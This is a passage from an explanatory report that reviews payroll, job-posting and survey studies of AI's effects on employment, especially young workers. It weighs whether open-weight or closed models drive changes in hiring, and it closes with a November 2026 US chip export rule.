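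Stevens's ratios suggest that the price of AI often had little influence on the decision to replace a freelancer. At three cents per dollar, a closed model does $1,000 of freelance work for $30, and an open model that is 90% cheaper does it for $3. The saving rises from $970 to $997, which would hardly change a firm's decision. At 30 cents per dollar, the saving rises from $700 to $970, a more noticeable difference, though the closed model is already much cheaper than the freelancer.

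These ratios describe work that firms had already handed to AI, so they are weaker evidence about work that was still too expensive to automate. An agent that reads thousands of pages for one small task may cost more than a freelancer if it runs on a closed model, but less if it runs on an open one. Open models could displace people from such work, and from work with records that firms aren't allowed to send to an outside developer.

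Competition from open models may also have lowered the price of closed models, though the earlier price studies could not establish by how much. If so, open models are partly responsible for both the work that closed models displaced and any jobs that the lower prices created. Lovely argues that R1 made it harder for American AI companies to earn a profit, which is consistent with this account.

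## What payroll and vacancy studies show about AI and employment

Payroll records and job advertisements show what employers did, so they are better evidence about jobs than forecasts or managers' opinions. Economists have used both to look for effects of AI on employment since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Most compare occupations or firms more exposed to AI with those less exposed, and they disagree about the results.

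### Young workers in US payroll records

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. They revised the study in August 2026 with data up to June 2026. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups, based on ratings of how far language models could take over their tasks.

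The sample showed no widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the group most exposed to AI.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse in exposed occupations. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing one result by the other gives the study's headline figure:

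0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with their employment in other occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19% is not a loss of jobs, though it is easy to mistake for one. About 57% of young workers in the sample were in exposed occupations in November 2022, so for every 1,000 young workers in the sample, the percentages work out as follows.

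| Young workers' jobs | November 2022 | June 2026 | If exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 570 | 507 | 627 |
| Less exposed occupations | 430 | 473 | 473 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 | 1,100 |

The gap between 507 and 627 is 120 jobs, but exposed occupations lost only 63. The other 57 are growth that never happened, and they count as missing only if exposed occupations would otherwise have grown by 10%. Less exposed occupations gained 43 jobs, so young workers as a group lost 20.

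The comparison can also count the same person twice. Suppose 20 of these young people would have started in exposed occupations but, because of AI, took less exposed jobs instead. Without that change, the exposed group would have had 527 jobs and the other group 453, and the gap would have been 12%. The change widens the gap to 19%, although the same number of young people have work.

Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even the full gap of 120 in 1,000 amounts to at most 1.2% of all its jobs. The gap is serious for new graduates but too small to show clearly in total employment.

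The gap has been growing, but more slowly than the headlines suggest. Earlier versions of the study reported gaps of 13% and then 16%, using a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm. The gap was already 15% in July 2025 by the simpler method.

Slower hiring accounts for the gap. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. Employment fell most in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude models to automate tasks. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of such use, and this association weakened with age. Where people mainly used Claude to support their own work, employment held steady or grew. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard this as their most direct evidence about how AI might be affecting jobs.

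### Interest rates, the pandemic and education

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make borrowing and expanding more expensive for firms. A firm that stops expanding can stop hiring without laying anyone off, which hurts people looking for a first job. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet are among the economists who have raised higher rates as an alternative explanation.

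Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that the occupations most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI. In the revised study, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, or by 17.8 points after controlling for sensitivity to interest rates. The gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

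This reply is good but incomplete. Its measure of sensitivity to interest rates is based on rate changes before 2020, mostly reflects industries that produce goods, and doesn't distinguish workers by age, so it could miss the effect of the 2022 rate increases on junior office staff.

In the same reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that other factors probably caused at least part of the decline before 2024. When they compared exposed and less exposed young workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of a general hiring freeze, the decline became noticeable only in 2024. By August 2026, these within-firm estimates had become more sensitive to how the researchers prepared the data.

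The pandemic also makes the trend harder to interpret, because exposed occupations, many of which people can do from home, did unusually well in 2020. Young workers' relative employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall, complete by November 2022, only undid the pandemic gain. A return to normal can't explain the other 17 points, which took the group below its pre-pandemic position.

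Education is a more serious problem for the study. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35% college graduates, so comparing occupations by exposure partly means comparing graduate with non-graduate work. Controlling for education cuts the 18-point decline to 9 points and, in a second sample, a 19-point decline to a statistically insignificant 6. Disrupted schooling during the pandemic could have made recent graduates less attractive to employers. But the control may also remove part of AI's real effect, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks.

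Finally, the size of the decline may be peculiar to ADP's clients, which include too many large firms and too few small ones. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by 13 points in the ADP sample but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where changes in the survey's weighting explain some of the difference.

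The direction of the gap is therefore better established than its size, and how much of it is due to AI is even less certain. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that they do not consider their study, or any other single study, definitive.

### Junior jobs at firms that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger come closer to observing AI use itself by comparing firms that have advertised for "GenAI integrators" with firms that have not. Their résumé data cover about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. By March 2025, 10,433 of these firms, less than 4%, had placed such an advertisement, but these adopters accounted for about 16% of the sample's employment.

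Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was down by about 9% relative to the others. There was no similar change in senior employment. As in the ADP records, junior employment fell mainly because hiring slowed. Junior staff left the adopters at a lower rate than before, relative to other firms. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in the adopters' advertisements for junior staff.

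If the adopters have 16% of junior jobs too, and AI did not affect the other firms, a 9% fall at the adopters removes about 1.4% of all junior jobs in the data. The loss would be smaller if other firms hired some of the applicants the adopters turned away. That hiring would also widen the gap between the two groups, so the 9% would overstate the fall at the adopters.

Adopters differ from other firms, and some other shock might have hit them harder. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested for this and found that trends within each industry did not explain the decline, and that junior employment at adopters did not respond unusually to interest rates. They also tracked junior employment before and after each firm's first advertisement for an integrator. They found no significant difference in the two years before the advertisement and an 8% fall two years after it.

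The decline's early start is still surprising, because few firms could have automated much work by early 2023 with a product only months old. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped filling posts they expected AI to take over soon. If so, some of the jobs could return if AI does less than those firms expected. But Hosseini and Lichtinger could not test this explanation directly, and the within-firm ADP estimates suggest that the decline started later.

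The study also counts a firm as a non-adopter if its staff use chatbots but it has never advertised for an integrator. This makes the two groups more alike than they appear, so the study probably understates the effect.

### Lost tasks and growing firms

A firm that needs fewer people for one kind of work may hire more for others. Hampole and colleagues studied both changes, and their paper is probably the source of the 6% figure in Meta's advertising. They found that a firm's demand for an occupation falls as the average AI exposure of the occupation's tasks rises, but falls less when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks.

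Suppose AI can do a fifth of an accountant's work. If that fifth is a single task, such as matching invoices to payments, the accountant can hand it over and spend the time on other tasks. If AI can instead do a fifth of every task, the accountant has no work to move to that AI can't partly do, and the firm is more likely to need fewer accountants.

Growth at firms that use AI then makes up for much of the lost demand. If heavier AI use makes a firm 6% larger after five years, in line with their estimate, but the firm needs 4% fewer invoice clerks for its size, it ends up with about 2% more clerks (0.96 × 1.06 ≈ 1.02). The 4% is invented, but the calculation shows how AI can have a strong effect on tasks and only a modest effect on jobs.

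Hampole and colleagues used firms' historical hiring ties with particular universities as an instrument to separate AI's effect from other causes of firm growth. This provides stronger evidence of causation than a comparison of trends. But the balance between lost tasks and growth may differ for language models, which their data largely exclude.

### Denmark

The best evidence from outside the United States comes from Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to official records of each person's pay and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the latest version of the Danish study, uses a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The survey covered 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers.

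Workers who used chatbots had the same earnings and recorded hours as comparable workers who didn't. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT appeared. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use also had the same changes in employment, hiring and layoffs as other workplaces.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment of early-career workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in the American studies, but workplaces that had adopted chatbots did not drive the decline. If AI were replacing these workers, we would expect the largest losses where employers promoted it most. This is a good reason to doubt that AI caused the Danish decline, and some reason to doubt it elsewhere, including in the United States.

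Workers in the comparison group also used chatbots, which weakens this reasoning. At workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Even where employers encouraged their use, offered training and provided their own chatbots, only 28% of workers used one daily. The study therefore compares workplaces with more and less chatbot use, and the difference may have been too small to affect hiring. Employers who had not adopted chatbots could also have cut recruitment because they expected to use AI later.

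The results may also differ from Hosseini and Lichtinger's because the two studies define adoption differently. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than hiring someone to build AI into the firm's systems. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before most of the recent progress in agents.

The survey supports the new-task effect. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the technology had taken on new tasks because of it, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% elsewhere. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks. The new tasks went to people who already had jobs, so they created new work without noticeably increasing hours worked.

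### Different answers from the same job advertisements

Job postings respond faster than employment, because a firm can stop advertising in a day. Three studies by economists in the US Federal Reserve system used job-posting data from the same company, Lightcast, and reached different conclusions.

The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) compared occupations nationwide using Anthropic's measure of exposure to AI. The measure depends on whether AI could do an occupation's tasks, whether people use Claude for them, and whether they use it to automate them. Postings for highly exposed occupations fell relative to others, but the decline began before ChatGPT's release and levelled off after 2023. Postings for junior and senior positions in those occupations moved roughly in parallel. The paper concluded that AI may have contributed to the slowdown in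 hiring but was not its main cause.

*AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, by Liu and Webber (2026) of the Federal Reserve Board, looked at total job postings instead of particular occupations. It found no sign that industries or firms with more AI advertised fewer jobs.

The Dallas Fed published the opposite finding in September 2026. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, by Dodini and Smith, compared occupations within the same industry in Texas, again using Anthropic's data. Postings were 5% lower by the end of 2023, and about 8% lower by early 2025, in occupations where AI could automate 10 percentage points more of the tasks.

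| Study | Measure of AI | Comparison | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed | Anthropic's score, with a cut-off at 0.2 | High- and low-exposure occupations nationwide | 2018 to 2025 | Decline began before ChatGPT |
| Liu and Webber | Firms' survey answers and requests for AI skills | Industries and firms with more or less AI | September 2023 to November 2025 | No decline in total postings |
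| Dodini and Smith | Share of tasks AI automates, from Anthropic's data | Occupations within the same Texas industry | Before ChatGPT to early 2026 | 8% fewer postings per 10 points of exposure |

Location doesn't explain the disagreement, because Dodini and Smith got similar results for the whole country. The comparison group matters more. If technology companies stop hiring after a boom, postings for programmers fall relative to postings for nurses even without AI. The New York economists' nationwide comparison includes that slump. Dodini and Smith compare programmers with other staff in the same industry, which removes the effect of a slump that hits everyone in the industry equally, but not of one that hits programmers harder than their colleagues.

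The results also depend on the starting date. Suppose postings for exposed occupations, relative to others, fall from 100 in early 2022 to 96 just before ChatGPT's release, and then to 90 by 2024. Measured from the release, they fell by about 6%, but AI may have contributed nothing if they would have kept falling anyway. The New York economists treated the earlier decline as a reason not to attribute the fall to AI. Their point applies to any study that measures the change from late 2022, although a decline that starts for one reason can continue for another.

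Liu and Webber ask a different question, and their answer is compatible with a moderate effect. They point out that a firm's total number of job ads stays the same if it advertises for salespeople instead of copywriters. Their data also begin ten months after ChatGPT's release, so they leave out the first changes.

Their industry estimates are also imprecise. One version, which allows six months for AI to affect hiring, gives an estimate of −0.032 with a standard error of 0.189. About 10% of businesses used AI, so the implied effect on postings is −0.3%, with a 95% range from about −4% to +3%. Their estimates for individual firms are much more precise, but they identify a firm's AI use from its advertisements for AI skills. A growing firm may advertise for those skills and for other staff at the same time, regardless of how AI affects its need for labour.

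Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced total online postings in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. These figures are much smaller than the 8% because AI automates only a few percent of the tasks in the average advertised job. If 10 points of exposure reduce postings by 8%, an average exposure of a little over 3 points reduces them by about 2.6%. Calculating the total from the effect on occupations seems to require assuming that AI had no effect on demand for jobs it can't automate. If firms used their savings to hire more people for those jobs, total postings fell by less than estimated.

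An effect of this size would fit the New York Fed's conclusion reasonably well. Lodefalk (2026) describes a widely shared chart in which US job openings fall by more than 30% after November 2022, so a 2.6% reduction would make AI a minor cause of the slowdown. The reduction could still matter a lot to people starting their careers. *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, 2026) connects the fall in demand with graduates' difficulty finding work.

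### When a junior job becomes a senior one

The New York economists found no difference between junior and senior postings, but *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) found one for software developers. It also used Lightcast data, and it counted a posting as junior if it asked for three years of experience or less. In the year after ChatGPT's release, junior software postings fell by about 15% relative to senior ones. Mechanical engineering, which is much less exposed to AI, showed no such change.

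Part of this decline may come from stricter experience requirements rather than fewer jobs. Westby and colleagues found that employers began to ask for more experience under the same job titles. Suppose a group of firms advertises 100 junior and 100 senior positions, then raises the experience requirement for eight of the junior ones to four years. The firms now have 92 junior and 108 senior postings. Junior postings have fallen by about 15% relative to senior ones (92/108 ≈ 0.85), but the firms still want to hire 200 people.

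The change affects graduates who no longer qualify, but it would not show up in a count of jobs because it alters who gets the job. Software development may also be unusual among exposed occupations, which would help explain why the New York Fed's broader group showed no divergence.

### Unemployment and the search for work

Slower hiring should make unemployed people take longer to find work, and recent evidence is consistent with this. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), published by the Cleveland Fed, found that unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations take longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing or leaving their jobs faster. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo 2026) also found larger falls in job-finding and job-switching among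 highly exposed workers.

Other researchers see little difference in unemployment between the workers most and least exposed to AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that the unemployment rate has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points for the least exposed. The results may conflict partly because researchers rank occupations by exposure in different ways.

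Different methods can also give different answers from the same dataset. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) used US survey data up to August 2025. It found almost no effect of AI on unemployment after weighting the less exposed occupations to match the earlier trend of the more exposed ones. A simple comparison without this weighting suggested that AI had raised unemployment by 1.2 percentage points, but the two groups had already been following different trends.

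Chen and colleagues also found that language models raised weekly earnings in exposed occupations by $89, in 2010 prices. This is hard to reconcile with the ADP and Danish results, which show little change in pay. A change in how the survey records high earnings may explain some of the increase. Until April 2024, the survey recorded all weekly earnings above $2,884 as $2,884. Afterwards, it recorded the earnings of the top 3% of earners as the average for that group. People in exposed occupations earn more, so the change probably raised their recorded earnings most.

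These conflicts are one reason to be cautious about strong conclusions. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reviews recent studies and finds that the evidence on AI's current effects is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature.

### Effects that a comparison removes

Even a perfect comparison of exposed and less exposed workers could not show how many jobs AI has created or destroyed. Suppose AI changes employment by *a* percent in every occupation, for example because cheaper services leave customers with more to spend. In exposed occupations, which have a share *m* of all jobs, it causes a further change of *b* percent. The total effect on employment is

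*a* + *m* × *b*

Subtracting one group's change from the other's leaves only *b*, because *a* is the same for both. Economists call this loss of *a* the missing intercept problem, and Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that it affects their study. In the invented economies below, exposed occupations account for 400 of every 1,000 jobs, and *b* is always −10.

| Effect on all occupations (*a*) | Change in exposed jobs | Change in other jobs | Gap a study would find | Net change in jobs |
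|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5% | −60 | −30 | −10 points | −90 |
| None | −40 | 0 | −10 points | −40 |
| +5% | −20 | +30 | −10 points | +10 |

A researcher would find the same gap in all three economies, even though AI destroys 90 jobs in one and adds 10 in another. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't has the same drawback. If adopters take customers from other firms, the gap between them combines the adopters' gains with their competitors' losses. If every firm benefits from cheaper services, the comparison leaves that benefit out.

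Total employment gives only a rough idea of *a*. Employment in the ADP sample grew by 6%, so AI can't have caused a collapse that nothing else offset. But the sample includes only firms that stayed in business and remained ADP clients, and such firms tend to grow faster than average. Without AI, employment might have grown by 5% or 8%, and a net effect of a few percent in either direction would be hard to distinguish from other influences on the economy.

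### Open and closed models in these data

The studies measure exposure to AI or adoption of it, but not what kind of model a firm uses. An accountant's tasks have the same exposure score whether the employer pays for Claude or runs an open model on its own computers. Either kind of firm could advertise a job for an integrator, and the Danish survey covered chatbots in general.

Several of the exposure measures could miss work that depends on open models. The New York and Dallas economists and Chen and colleagues relied on records of how people use Claude, a closed model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same source to separate automation from support. If hospitals and banks automate confidential work only with open models, the affected jobs could get low exposure scores and end up in the comparison group.

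Timing offers limited evidence about the role of open models. The gap for young workers in the ADP records had already reached 15% by July 2025, when open models accounted for only about 4% of revenue on OpenRouter. Open models overtook closed models in OpenRouter's token counts during 2026, and by June the gap had grown by only four more points. Any contribution AI made to the first 15 points probably came mostly through closed products, although competition from open models may have made those products cheaper or better.

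The later widening doesn't show an effect of openness either, because closed models also improved that year. Separating the effects of open and closed models requires measuring each firm's exposure to both types, as a November 2026 study of job postings did.

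## Job postings at firms exposed to open and to closed models

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) measured US companies' exposure to open and to closed models separately, then tracked how many jobs the companies advertised. Companies more exposed to agents running on closed models later advertised fewer jobs, while exposure to agents running on open models made no measurable difference. The study gives little support for concluding that open models do no harm.

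### Measuring exposure through share prices

The economists had OpenRouter records covering about two quadrillion tokens and more than 400 models. They classed 1.1 quadrillion of these tokens as agentic, meaning that they came from responses that ended with the model calling an outside tool, for example to query a database or edit a file. Agentic tokens rose from 8–9% of the total between June and September 2025 to 77% in September 2026.

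The hiring data came from Lightcast, which collected nearly 194 million US job postings between January 2022 and July 2026. Borri and colleagues matched employers and their subsidiaries to publicly listed companies, and kept the 1,784 that averaged at least eight postings a month in 2024. These companies placed 34.8 million postings, about 18% of the total, or an average of 334 a month each.

OpenRouter's users are anonymous, so the economists could not look up which models a company used. They inferred its exposure from its share price instead, by estimating this equation over 26 weeks:

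*r* = *α* + *β* × *F* + *γ* × *m* + error

Here *r* is the company's weekly share return, *m* is the return on the whole stock market, and *F* is that week's growth in agentic tokens on OpenRouter. The exposure, *β*, measures how the shares move with growth in agent use after allowing for the market. If a retailer's shares tend to do half a percent better than expected from the market's return in weeks when agent use grows unusually fast, the retailer has a positive exposure. A hospital chain whose shares tend to do half a percent worse than expected in those weeks has a negative exposure.

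High exposure therefore means that investors seem to expect a company to gain from agents, not that agents threaten it. A software seller whose shares fall because agents might replace its product counts as less exposed than a company that agents don't affect.

The method assumes that investors know something about how companies will use agents. To check this, the economists searched the companies' regulatory filings. A company with one standard deviation more exposure was 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention agents in the next six months, compared with an average of 5.5%. The exposure measure does reflect something about agents, but most filings didn't mention them, even among highly exposed companies.

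### Fewer postings at exposed companies

Borri and colleagues compared each company's average monthly postings over the next six months with its average over the previous three. They adjusted for the month, the industry and nine company characteristics, such as size, profitability and recent share performance. One standard deviation more exposure predicted 2.11% lower growth in postings over six months and 3.20% over nine. For example, if two otherwise similar companies each advertised 100 jobs a month and the less exposed one continued to do so, a company one standard deviation more exposed would average about 98 over the next six months.

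Exposure to AI use in general did not predict lower growth once the economists also accounted for exposure to agents. This may be why studies of AI as a whole find weaker effects on total postings, though those studies also measure exposure differently.

A company's share price and recruitment can also move together for other reasons, such as a planned reorganisation. To reduce this problem, the economists studied the release of Claude Code 2.0, a new version of Anthropic's programming agent, on September 29, 2025. They fixed each company's exposure at its value three days earlier, so later share prices could not affect it. One standard deviation more exposure predicted 4.73% lower posting growth over the six months after the release and 4.33% lower growth over nine months.

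The decline was much smaller for senior jobs. The estimates below also control for exposure to AI in general, which reduces the overall six-month decline to 4.15%, or about 82 fewer postings out of 2,006 at the average company.

| Type of posting | Change per standard deviation of exposure | Statistically significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Senior jobs | −0.4% | No |
| All other jobs | −4.5% | Yes |
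| Six or more years' experience required | +1.5% | No |
| Up to five years' experience required | −4.9% | Yes |
| Applicants expected to use AI tools | −0.2% | No |
| No mention of using AI tools | −5.2% | Yes |

This pattern differs somewhat from the one in the payroll studies, where beginners lost most. Borri and colleagues found that postings fell by 5.0% for junior jobs and 3.7% for all others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Senior jobs, which make up only about 11% of postings, differ from all the jobs below them. Advertised pay did not fall at the more exposed companies.

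### Doubts about the cause

From January 2024 until the release, exposure had no statistically significant relation to postings in any month. This supports the economists' assumption that more and less exposed companies would have followed the same trend without the release. However, the monthly estimates after the release have a margin of error of four to five percentage points. If the earlier estimates were equally imprecise, moderate differences between the companies could have gone unnoticed.

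Grouping the companies by exposure also shows where the gap came from.

| Companies by exposure before the release | Change in postings over six months | Change over nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Least exposed quarter | +1.4% | +7.1% |
| Second quarter | −4.5% | −0.5% |
| Third quarter | −5.1% | −1.6% |
| Most exposed quarter | −6.3% | −1.3% |

*Approximate averages, without adjustment for industry or company characteristics.*

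Nine months after the release, the most exposed companies were advertising almost as many jobs as before, while the least exposed were advertising 7% more. The other three groups barely differed from one another, which is odd if each step up in exposure to agents reduces hiring. The least exposed quarter probably consists largely of companies whose shares fell when agent use grew. Healthcare companies had the most negative average exposure of any industry.

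The kinds of jobs affected are also surprising. Claude Code is a tool for programmers, yet the decline among technology and telecom companies was small and statistically insignificant. Across all companies, the estimated decline was 2.8% for production and transport jobs and 2.7% for sales and office jobs, even though an AI agent can do far more of an office clerk's work than a van driver's. A company might freeze all recruitment while it works out what agents can do, but a decline this broad could also mean that the exposure measure reflects something else about these companies.

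Trade policy is one possible confounder. The 26 weeks used to measure exposure before the release included the market turmoil over US tariffs in April 2025, when agent use on OpenRouter was also growing very fast. Subtracting the market's overall movement doesn't remove the different effects of tariffs on different companies. If those effects happened to coincide with changes in agent use, a company exposed to tariffs could wrongly appear exposed to agents, and the tariffs might also have changed its hiring.

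The economists' other checks support their finding. The relation held within occupations, with a decline of 3.3% over six months, and in all four regions of the United States. In the calculations that did not rely on the release, it also held when they measured exposure over periods of 20 to 34 weeks. Companies more exposed to agents therefore probably advertised fewer jobs than similar companies, but it is less certain that agents were the reason.

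### The open and closed comparison

Borri and colleagues then measured each company's exposure to agentic tokens from open and closed models separately, and repeated their analysis of the Claude Code release with each measure. One standard deviation more exposure to closed models predicted 4.67% lower posting growth over six months. The same increase in exposure to open models predicted 0.22% higher growth, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

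The paper reports a *t*-statistic for each estimate, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. Dividing the estimate by *t* therefore gives the standard error, and an approximate 95% range is

estimate ± 1.96 × (estimate / *t*)

For closed models, the standard error is 4.67 / 2.98, or about 1.57, and the range extends 3.1 points on either side. The table also includes estimates from the economists' other method, which updates exposure every month and does not depend on the Claude Code release.

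| Exposure | Estimate over six months | *t*-statistic | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models, fixed before the release | −4.67% | −2.98 | −7.7% to −1.6% |
| Open models, fixed before the release | +0.22% | 0.16 | −2.5% to +2.9% |
| Closed models, updated monthly | −1.96% | −2.59 | −3.4% to −0.5% |
| Open models, updated monthly | −0.99% | −1.19 | −2.6% to +0.6% |

If the method is sound, the range for closed exposure rules out the possibility that it had no relation to postings. The size of the decline is still very uncertain, since it could be under 2% or over 7%. The range for open exposure runs from a decline of about 2.5% to an increase of about 2.9%, or from about 50 fewer postings to about 58 more in six months at the average company. It excludes a decline as large as the closed estimate, but includes one of 2.11%, the study's main result for agents in general.

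The test could easily have missed a real effect. Its standard error was about 1.38, so it had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 3.9% or larger.

The two estimates before the release differ by 4.9 points, but the paper doesn't report a test of this difference. If the estimates were independent, the 95% range for the difference would be about 0.8 to 9.0 points, and chance alone would probably not explain it, but they are not fully independent because they come from the same companies. When exposure is updated monthly, the open estimate is about half the closed one, and the gap could well be due to chance.

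### Whether open models do no harm

Claude Code runs on Anthropic's closed models, so its release improved closed agents but not open ones. Even if open agents also replace workers, the release would not have made them replace more. An equivalent test for open models would use the release of a much better open agent.

Agents also made little use of open models when the economists measured exposure. Open models accounted for 9% of agentic tokens in those weeks, or roughly 0.6 trillion in half a year. By September 2026, agents were sending that many tokens through OpenRouter in just over an hour. With so few tokens, a handful of heavy users could change the weekly growth rate, and investors had little reason to respond.

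Random error of this kind pulls an estimate towards zero. If three quarters of the variation in companies' measured exposure to open models were noise, a true decline of 4% would appear as a decline of 2%, which is within the range. The closed measure has the same weakness but is based on about ten times as many tokens. Closed models dominated agent use at the time, so the closed result is nearly the same finding as the result for all agents, −4.73%.

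Updating exposure monthly only partly solves the problem. Open models had 65% of agentic tokens over all the weeks used for monthly updating, but that figure mostly reflects the latest months because use was growing fast. The postings data end in July 2026, so a six-month comparison can't use exposure measured after January, and most of open models' rise on OpenRouter came after that.

Share prices may also be less useful for identifying companies that use open models than those that use closed ones, because investors may pay less attention to open models or expect companies to profit less from them. In their earlier paper on stock returns, Borri and colleagues found that shares of the companies most exposed to closed-model use returned 0.52 percentage points a week more than shares of the least exposed. For open-model use, the difference was 0.23 points and not statistically significant.

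Estimating the effects of open and closed exposure separately is also a problem because the two exposures may be correlated across companies. If that correlation were −0.3, and other factors made no difference, the separate estimates of −4.67% for closed exposure and +0.22% for open exposure would imply effects of about −5.1% and −1.3%. With a correlation of +0.3, the open effect would instead be about +1.8%. Weekly growth in open and closed agent use was almost uncorrelated (0.04), but companies' exposures could still be correlated. Including both exposures in one regression would help separate their effects.

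OpenRouter's records also leave out models that hospitals and banks run on their own machines. The exposure measure would still reflect this use if it grew in step with use on OpenRouter, but use for confidential work may have grown at different times. The study covers only listed companies, so it misses small firms, which the Linux Foundation found more likely to adopt open source AI. It also misses the many start-ups that host or adapt open models, and any jobs they created.

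If competition from open models led Anthropic to offer a better agent at the same price, any resulting fall in hiring would appear under exposure to closed models. Like other studies that compare companies, this one would also miss any effect that open models had on all companies equally.

For the same reasons, the result for open models is not evidence that they create jobs. Its range includes modest gains and losses, and it covers job postings rather than employment. Suppose a company with 1,000 staff usually posts 100 jobs in six months. A 4.67% decline means about five fewer postings. If each would have led to one hire, the company ends up with 0.5% fewer staff, unless five people who would have left decide to stay.

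Repeating the test with later data could give a different answer. In a sample of OpenRouter requests from June to October 2026, open models handled 72% of tokens in agent tasks, such as carrying out workflows, and 70% in programming. Their share was 43% in customer support, one of the kinds of work most often mentioned in the debate about displacement.

### Studies that could isolate openness

To isolate the effect of openness, researchers need companies or occupations that differ in their access to open models but have the same access to closed ones. They would also need about 15 times as many companies, or roughly 21,000, to detect a 1% effect as reliably as this study could detect a 3.9% effect, if the data were otherwise equally noisy.

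The most direct approach would be for researchers to link payroll data, including data from hosting companies and contractors, to records of which models each firm runs, what tasks it uses them for and when it started. Cloud companies already hold some of these records, but researchers would also need data on models that firms run on their own servers.

Such records alone would not establish cause. A firm that moves from a closed model to an open one to save money may be cutting staff for the same reason. Researchers would need to study firms that switched for reasons unrelated to their staffing plans, such as a new rule that prevents them from sending customer data to an outside developer. They would also have to check that the rule did not affect hiring in other ways.

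Researchers could also use the release dates of open models. Each release is available worldwide at once, but it improves only some kinds of work. One model might be the first open model to write good Korean, and another the first to read scanned invoices reliably. Researchers could compare employment in the newly affected work with employment in work that open models still did badly. For each release, they would need test scores for the relevant tasks, the ability and price of the best closed model at the time, and evidence that employers adopted the new model. Without the closed-model data, they could mistake the effect of better AI for the effect of openness.

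For their paper on stock returns, Borri and colleagues already compiled a calendar of major model releases, including those from DeepSeek, Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They could repeat the Claude Code analysis for a major open release in 2026, measuring exposure just beforehand, when open models carried far more agent traffic. Developers often release models within weeks of one another, so the best candidates would be open releases with no important closed release around the same time.

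Studying licence changes would let researchers hold the model's ability constant. For example, a developer might publish weights for research only and later allow commercial use of the same weights. Researchers could then compare firms that gained permission with firms that already had it, perhaps through a separate agreement. They would need the exact terms and dates, a list of the firms covered, and evidence that firms had obeyed the earlier restriction, since the change would make little difference to firms that had ignored it.

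Existing cases are harder to study. Llama's restriction on large commercial users affects few companies. Meta briefly turned away from open models in 2026, but companies could keep the Llama models they already had or switch to a Chinese one. Researchers would have to find out which companies had been waiting for Meta's next release and what they did instead.

### The November 2026 chip rule

A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls chip exports, might cause a larger interruption. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule should prevent companies from getting around export restrictions by using American chips remotely in other countries.

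The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also extends licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

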